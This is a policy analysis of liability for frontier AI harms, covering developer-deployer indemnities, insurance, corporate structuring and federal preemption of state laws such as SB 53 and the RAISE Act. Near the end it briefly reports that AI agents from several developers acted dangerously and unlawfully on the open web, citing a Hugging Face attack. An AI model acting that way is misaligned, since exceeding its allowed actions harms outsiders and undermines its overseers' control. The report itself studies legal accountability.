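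An informed firm would refuse this second deal. The indemnity saves the developer $660,000 a year ($300,000 for the test and $360,000 in expected damages), but it costs the firm $1.16 million. No discount the developer would offer could make up for that. Even a developer with no competitors would do better to keep its share of the liability and charge a higher price. Bargaining power alone therefore doesn't explain why harmful indemnities exist. Customers also have to misunderstand the risk, or someone outside the contract has to bear part of the loss.

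In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) reached a similar result for products such as guns and cars. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule in their basic model is to hold only users liable, because users then demand safe products. But the model assumes that buyers can observe a product's safety perfectly, which is far from true of frontier models.

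### The case for voiding

A deployer usually reaches a model over the internet, so it can test the model's answers but can't inspect the weights, the training data or the developer's unpublished test results. SB 53's transparency reports don't make up for this, because they concern catastrophic risk and not whether a model converts milligrams correctly.

The developer is also often better placed to prevent the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that developers can reduce losses more cheaply than users or operators. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more than operators do. An operator can check a dose recommendation before a doctor sees it, but has fewer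 chances to catch a mistake by an agent that works alone for hours.

Standard terms make the problem worse because few small firms will pay a lawyer to study a clause about an unlikely accident, especially if the developer won't change it. Developers then have little reason to compete by offering a better clause.

The argument for voiding these contracts is simplest for state penalties. Only the developer can publish its framework or report its own safety incidents. If a customer has to repay the penalty, the developer has less reason to obey the law, and the customer can do nothing to prevent the violation. It is also unfair to punish the customer for a violation it had no part in, even if it agreed to pay.

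*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a contract between a deployer and a model provider allocates nothing to the person harmed. Defenders of these contracts can reply that businesses should be free to make their own bargains, but the patients in the example never agreed to face a 7% chance of an accident instead of 3%.

### The case against

One objection to voiding these contracts is that deployers also need a reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Shavell's work to argue that when several parties can reduce a risk, any party without liability has too little incentive to do so. If the developer had to pay for every accident, the firm would skip its own test and the chance of an accident would be 6%. But voiding the indemnity leaves the firm responsible for its 40% share. The objection applies better to the AI LEAD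 Act, which would require courts to dismiss some deployers from a case altogether.

Voiding indemnities would probably raise prices. In the example, the developer might increase its annual fee by as much as $660,000, but the firm would still be at least $500,000 better off because its other costs would fall by $1.16 million.

Higher prices do more damage when the developer has to pay for its customers' mistakes and some customers are more careful than others. Suppose 90 careful customers each cause $10,000 of expected harm a year, and 10 careless ones each cause $500,000. A developer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone an extra $59,000. A careful customer leaves if it would pay only $40,000 extra, even though that would more than cover its $10,000 of expected harm, and the average cost of the remaining customers goes up. Hay and Spier found that when safe users are more sensitive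 to price than dangerous ones, it can be better to put no liability on the manufacturer, even if users can't pay for the harm. A state can largely avoid this problem by letting developers enforce indemnities that cover only the customer's own carelessness.

Shifting liability back to developers may also fail to prevent many everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety before negotiating its fees, so it receives only part of the benefit. For example, an improvement that costs $3 million might save ten customers $800,000 each, or $8 million in total. If the provider can capture only a quarter of that through its fees, it gets $2 million and doesn't make the improvement. In the model, making the provider liable for accidents leads it to charge higher fees but not to invest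 more in safety.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum safety standard would work better than a rule about contracts, though a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. But Tsoy assumes that the firms know how safe the provider's AI is when they negotiate, and that they bear all the accident costs counted in the model. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of the state laws.

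Polinsky and Shavell (2010) noted that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to transfer a dollar to the victim of a product accident. They concluded that product liability is often unwarranted where market forces and regulation are strong. Their argument concerns harm to a manufacturer's customers, who can choose another product, so it is weaker for patients who never chose the model.

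An indemnity can save some of this expense because the two companies don't have to argue about their shares of the blame. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove those shares when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. But even if the dispute over the dosing tool cost $2 million, a 3% annual chance of it would mean an expected cost of $60,000 a year, which is less than the $500,000 a year the two companies together lose when the developer skips its test.

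The objection is strongest for open-weight developers, who publish a model for anyone to download, often for free. They can't monitor later use, charge risky users more or recall the model. A licence that disclaims liability may be their only contractual protection. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that removing the safeguards from a model accessed through a developer's service should reduce the developer's liability and increase that of the deployer or user. The same reasoning could protect an open-weight developer even if its disclaimer were void. But a court might still hold the developer partly responsible, since people predictably remove safeguards from open models. If it were liable for 5% of a $20 million loss, it would owe $1 million, even if it had earned nothing from the model.

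An open-weight developer can still test the model before publishing it, and decide not to publish. A state could preserve the incentive to take these precautions by voiding liability disclaimers for flaws in the original model, while enforcing them for harm caused by someone else's changes.

### When the deployer cannot pay

A company is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Because they can lose only $30,000, they take too little care and may engage in activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile.

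This may be a good reason to void indemnities from small deployers, depending on whether injured people can also sue the developer. The table covers a case where patients can collect the full $20 million from either company, as they generally can for financial losses in California, and where the firm can't check the developer's precautions.

| Most the firm can pay | Who runs a test if the indemnity is void | Who runs a test if it is valid |
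|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Developer only (6% chance of an accident) | Developer only (6%) |
| $10 million | Both (3%) | Both (3%) |
| $30 million | Both (3%) | Firm only (7%) |

If the firm has only $5 million, the developer still faces the other $15 million, so it runs its test. This is close to Hay and Spier's recommendation that, when users are broadly alike and can't pay in full, the user pays what it can and the manufacturer covers the rest. The indemnity weakens the developer's care only when the firm can pay more than $12.5 million.

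Voiding the indemnity doesn't make the $5 million firm more careful, either. Its test costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of losing $5 million by 3 percentage points, which is worth only $150,000. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can help here, because a company that takes proper care isn't liable. If the developer has run its test, the firm faces a 6% chance of losing $5 million without its own test, or $300,000 in expected damages, which it can avoid by spending $200,000. But patients may get nothing if both companies were careful.

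The result is much worse if injured people can't sue the developer, for example because they accepted a valid waiver in its terms of use. The developer then has no reason to run its test, the $5 million firm doesn't run one either, and the chance of an accident is 10%. The victims recover at most a quarter of their losses. User waivers therefore need a stricter rule than indemnities between businesses.

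Dari Mattiacci (2003) adds that a legal cap on liability can have the same effect as limited assets, and that the effect depends largely on the kind of precaution. Suppose the firm could install an alarm that cut the harm from $20 million to $10 million. If it had only $5 million, it would lose everything either way, so the threat of damages would give it no reason to buy the alarm.

### Narrower rules

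A legislature doesn't have to choose between enforcing all of these terms and voiding them all.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Void terms only for consumers and small firms | Protects those least able to inspect a model or bargain | Misses the rich deployers whose indemnities most weaken a developer's care |
| Void terms only for gross negligence | Leaves ordinary business bargains alone | Would probably not cover the developer's missed test |
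| Void terms only for state penalties | Customers can't prevent the violation anyway | Does nothing about injury claims |
| Void terms only for catastrophic harm | Saves deployers from promises that could bankrupt them | Barely affects the developer's incentives, since few deployers could pay |
| Void terms that cover a company's own fault | Keeps both companies responsible for their own precautions | Courts must divide the blame |

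A special rule voiding these contracts would help consumers more than small firms. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) notes that courts can strike out extremely one-sided terms, but have often enforced one-sided consumer contracts. A small firm would gain less, because it may lose everything it has with or without the indemnity.

The rule for catastrophic harm has a similar limit. If a disaster costs $1 billion and the deployer has $30 million, the indemnity reduces the developer's bill by only 3%. The indemnity would matter much more if the deployer were another technology giant.

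Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a contract can't make a developer or deployer pay damages for the other's own violation. The law applies when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer them credit, and the decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws. Courts divide liability between the developer and deployer by relative fault. The governor signed the bill on May 14, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

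The developer can still rely on its indemnity if it met its own disclosure duties and the deployer used the tool in a way the developer hadn't intended, advertised or agreed to. The Colorado General Assembly also left companies free to buy insurance and to enforce their other contract terms.

A state could extend this approach to injuries caused by frontier models by voiding any term that makes a customer pay for the developer's fault when an outsider is hurt, including a cap that stops the customer from recovering the developer's share. It could also void any term that passes a state penalty on to the customer. Developers could still make customers pay for their own mistakes and limit claims for lost profits. This would protect the developer's incentive to run its test without removing the customer's.

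### Splitting a company to limit its liability

A developer can also limit its liability without involving its customers. Suppose it puts a risky model in a subsidiary with $10 million and keeps the rest of its cash and its data centres in the parent company. If the model causes $500 million of harm, the subsidiary goes bankrupt. Courts normally treat the two as separate companies, though they can sometimes make the parent pay, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil".

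Under section 22606(c)(2) of SB 1047, the California Legislature would have required courts to disregard that separation, as far as the law allowed, if two conditions were met:

1. The affiliated companies took steps, when developing their corporate structure, to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability.
2. As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or make an injunction ineffective.

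Each affiliate would then have been liable for the full amount. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the second condition in the March 2024 version mentioned only penalties and injunctive relief. The final text added damages.

The first condition would have been hard to prove, because companies also create subsidiaries to attract investors or reduce taxes, and the best evidence of a different purpose might be confidential advice from their lawyers. The rule also covered only recovery under the bill's enforcement section, so injured people bringing ordinary negligence claims would probably still have had to pierce the corporate veil.

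SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue in deciding whether a developer is large, which makes it harder to escape the act by splitting up. But its penalty clause doesn't make affiliates pay one another's penalties. Few developers would reorganise just to avoid a penalty capped at $1 million per violation, whereas the prospect of a huge injury claim would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

Selling a model could also shift liability. Under the New York Legislature's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced, a company that received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model would have become the "large developer" responsible for it. That makes sense for a genuine sale to a capable buyer, but it could have let a developer transfer a dangerous model, and responsibility for it, to a company with few assets.

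Borrowing can also protect assets from accident victims. A secured lender has first claim on particular property if the borrower goes bankrupt. If a developer owns $10 billion of chips and has borrowed $9 billion against them, only $1 billion of the chips' value is left for victims. *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006) finds that, for a given amount of borrowing, secured debt gives a business owner better incentives to take care than lower-priority debt or outside shareholders. But owners take on too much secured debt, which makes them less careful. SB 1047's rule on affiliates would not have made an independent lender pay.

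### Insurance

Like an indemnity, an insurance policy makes someone else pay for a developer's mistakes. But an insurer chooses the risk and charges for it, and can inspect the company, raise the premium or refuse cover. A deployer that accepts a standard indemnity clause usually does none of these things.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000, but the expected harm is $10,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a $5,000 premium and so bear more of the cost of their activity. A precaution that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to them without insurance and $500 with it, if the insurer lowers the premium to reflect the reduced risk.

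The same thing could happen to the software firm with $5 million. If the indemnity is void and the firm has to insure its full $8 million share of the harm, running the test reduces its fair premium from $480,000 to $240,000. That saving is more than the test costs, so the firm runs it. But if the insurer can't tell whether the firm ran the test, the premium stays the same and compulsory insurance makes the firm less careful than before.

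Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for losses caused by the insured's wilful act, but lets them cover negligence. In *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993), an appeal court held that an act is wilful if the company meant to cause damage or knew that damage was highly probable. A developer that negligently skips a test can therefore probably still claim on its insurance. If it releases a model that it knows will very probably hurt people, the victims have to rely on the developer's own assets.

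Insurers can also exclude AI losses in their policies. Trout found that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by 2025, usually under wording that doesn't mention AI. But Trout also found that more insurers were adding exclusions as losses grew. If a deployer's policy excludes AI, the deployer has only its own assets to back a promise to indemnify a developer.

Catastrophes are much harder to insure. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These exclusions overlap with the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. He also estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total.

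The largest developers could probably pay $20 billion themselves. Trout thought this was clear for companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft but less clear for start-ups. He counted Anthropic as a start-up, but it has grown much larger since he wrote.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, supports compulsory insurance for catastrophes. He argues that developers underinvest in safety because they are racing for customers, they are often overconfident, and their safety research also benefits their rivals. He thinks a broad requirement to insure against ordinary accidents would do less good because market pressure already discourages them. He wants the law to encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Under his proposal, developers couldn't meet the catastrophe requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns and uses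 only to insure itself.

Members of a mutual would have a financial reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But the mutual would still have to meet Shavell's condition that the insurer can observe how careful each developer is. Illinois's audits could help from 2028, but they only check whether a developer followed its own framework. The insurer would also need its own experts and the right to inspect unreleased models.

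## Federal preemption and constitutional challenges to state enforcement

Congress can override the state laws that authorize penalties, injunctions and whistleblower claims, and federal courts can strike them down. As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden any of the three frontier AI laws, and no court is known to have blocked one. But a federal appeals court is considering a challenge to another California disclosure law, and its ruling could affect whether states can make developers publish safety frameworks.

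### Three grounds for blocking a state case

Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress can specify which state laws it is displacing. Even if it doesn't, a state law is preempted when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The Constitution also gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. This rule, the "dormant Commerce Clause", applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

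The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that requires a company to publish a safety framework compels speech, so a court has to decide how strong the state's reasons must be.

| Ground | Tools most at risk | Tools least at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Penalties under SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | None, if Congress words the act broadly enough |
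| Interstate commerce | Injunctions that control work in other states | Retaliation claims by employees in the state |
| Compelled speech | Penalties for failing to publish a framework or file a report | Nuisance and retaliation claims |

The Commerce Clause argument against the frontier AI laws looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, and a developer can publish one framework for the whole country. Publishing a framework is also much cheaper than rebuilding farms.

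A developer would have a better Commerce Clause argument against an injunction like the one Florida wants, which would stop OpenAI from developing models in California. Florida could still reply that OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Floridians. Congress could also defeat the argument by expressly authorizing state rules that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

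Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued Attorney General Bonta three days before the law took effect, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

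xAI argues that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. It also alleges viewpoint discrimination, because California lets developers keep training data secret for security and military models but not for creative-writing models (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). The speech claims matter most for other states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on them could affect SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, whereas the trade-secret and vagueness claims probably threaten only AB 2013.

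The result depends largely on which of three tests the court applies:

- Under the most lenient, from *Zauderer* (1985), a state may generally require a business to disclose facts that are not controversial, if the disclosure serves a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome.
- Under the intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.
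- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws pass.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He applied intermediate scrutiny because he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, as they help people choose between AI models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood. He left open whether further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the law lists precisely what a "high-level summary" must include.

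The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard argument on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. Bernal has paused his case in the meantime, but developers must still publish the summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the test the judges choose would guide later cases.

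### What the reasoning would mean for safety frameworks

SB 53 serves a more important purpose than AB 2013, because preventing mass casualties matters more than helping customers compare products. That would help California under any of the three tests. But Bernal's reason for treating the training-data summaries as commercial speech fits safety frameworks less well, because a framework also covers models that a developer uses only internally and customers cannot buy.

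A framework contains judgements as well as facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because this forced companies to give opinions. A developer could make the same objection to SB 53's requirement that it describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk. California would answer that the children's law was about harmful speech, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

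In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). If judges treat SB 53 similarly, the duty to report an incident would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than the duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk.

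Losing the duty to publish would also weaken whistleblower protection. If a court struck down the whole framework duty, skipping a promised test might no longer violate any law, and California's general rule might not protect an engineer who reported it. The state could still sue a company that misled customers about a framework it had chosen to publish, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

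Rules that directly regulate conduct rather than speech, such as a duty to test a model for biological-weapons risks or SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, are less exposed to free-speech challenges. California relied on transparency instead, which avoided many of the industry's objections to SB 1047 but made its law more vulnerable to those challenges.

Supporters of disclosure laws expect California to win. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that SpaceXAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends free speech against the government, describes its brief asking the court to give states substantial leeway. Even if the state wins under the intermediate test, developers would still have a plausible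 basis for asking judges to pause each new law.

### What the federal government has done

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since 2025. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). LawAI notes that the order suggests arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or are preempted by federal law, but also permits any other legal basis.

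An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts (ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025)). The task force would also struggle to argue that existing federal rules displace SB 53. The scheme for testing models before release that the White House announced in June 2026 is voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so a developer can take part in it and still obey SB 53.

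Trump also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money (Route Fifty, *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation*, 2025). Two House Republicans asked the department to include the RAISE Act (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). As of June, the department had not published the list (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Listing the act would put pressure on New York's legislators, but the state's attorney general could still sue developers.

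In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. This appears to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order (Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026)). The department did not tell Axios whether the intervention was part of the task force's work. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument has no obvious use against SB 53. Colorado has since repealed the law.

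In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The department is not known to have sued over any of the three frontier AI laws.

### Bills and drafts in Congress

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it would do to state law |
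|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it in July 2025 | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Cannot displace it, but directs lawsuits and funding limits |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Proposal | Displace existing and future state AI laws with a light national framework |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the House, not law | Set uniform national standards |
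| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Proposal | Override state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal, under revision | Override some state AI laws |

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, with colleagues from both parties. An earlier draft by the two would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Those subjects cover nearly everything a state can penalise under the three enacted laws, so preemption on all of them would leave little of those laws to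 enforce.

The Senate draft would offer more in return. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That would revive two of the strongest ideas in SB 1047 at the national level, though state attorneys general might have no power to enforce them.

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Critics thought the draft bill that leaked in October did not meet that condition. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could forestall stronger rules.

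Anthropic said it would rewrite the preemption wording in its draft AI safety bill, which it acknowledged was imprecise, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation at length. Cimino wanted common federal standards for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, and said the draft let states keep whistleblower laws, child protection and common-law liability. The revision would make clearer that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

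### Why general law may survive

If Congress displaced only state laws that specifically regulate AI models, attorneys general could no longer seek the penalties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. They could probably still use unfair-competition and nuisance law, which apply to every kind of business. The House's 2025 moratorium exempted general laws that treated AI systems like comparable systems without AI.

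The Labor Commissioner could likewise still enforce California's general whistleblower rule. SB 53's own whistleblower section applies only to frontier developers, so Congress would need to exempt it from preemption. The general rule also protects reports of federal violations, so if Congress required developers to follow their frameworks, the rule would still protect the engineer who reported a skipped test.

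Broader wording could also displace the general laws. Federal law bars states from enforcing laws "related to" airline prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that similar wording barred state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer-protection law against misleading fare advertisements. If Congress displaced every state law "related to the development or safety of AI models", a developer could make the same argument against California's suit over the Hugging Face attack.

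The word "requirement" can also cover common-law duties. The Court read it that way in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), so a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices defeated a patient's negligence claims. Cimino cited both medical devices and nuclear safety as examples of ordinary preemption, but the Court has treated tort claims differently in the two fields. States may not regulate nuclear safety, yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Court held that federal law did not bar a $10 million punitive award over plutonium contamination.

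A federal preemption law that exempted only "common law" would not clearly protect California's case against OpenAI, since the Unfair Competition Law is a statute and the state's nuisance rules are in its Civil Code. Congress could avoid this problem by exempting all generally applicable laws, whether legislators or judges made them. If Congress said that states may not "enforce" certain laws, a developer could try to end a pending case, which it could not do if Congress only stopped states from enacting new ones.

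A saving clause does not protect every state claim from federal preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, even though the statute expressly preserved common-law liability. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between safety devices, and the claim conflicted with that plan. If a federal agency approved a particular way of testing AI agents, a developer could similarly argue that a state judge may not rule that method a nuisance.

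### One national rule or state oversight

One argument for a single national rule is that developers sell the same models in every state, yet California and New York have already enacted different deadlines for reporting incidents. More states could add different audit requirements and definitions. Another argument is that a federal regulator could compare incidents across the country and use classified information about foreign threats. CCIA, the trade group that opposed New York's higher penalties, is still arguing for a single rulebook after tech companies lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

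Differences between the current laws are a modest burden for a large developer. If all 50 states had their own version and complying with each cost $1 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of that revenue on compliance. Contradictory requirements would be a bigger problem, such as one state requiring a safeguard that another prohibits, but the three enacted laws mostly copy one another. CSIS argues that the states are useful test beds because Congress can learn from both the stricter bills that failed and the moderate ones that became law.

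In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximise profit;
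- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

The letter's signatories include the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois. They cited the Hugging Face attack and later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their agents had also acted dangerously and unlawfully on the open web. The signatories want more federal regulation, which suggests they are not defending local rules for their own sake. They have an interest in keeping their own powers, but state enforcement also lets states act if a federal agency lacks staff or is too close to the industry.

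Congress could meet much of the industry's demand for uniformity and still let states enforce the law. The federal law on children's online privacy displaces inconsistent state rules but lets state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal ones. A frontier AI law could likewise set one reporting deadline and one form of audit, and let states enforce both. That would still fall short of the letter's demand, because a state could no longer require more than Congress did on those subjects.

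Cimino warned that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that limits neither state nor federal regulation, so supporters of federal safety rules may have to accept some preemption to win votes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to continue to differ but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto such a standard. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
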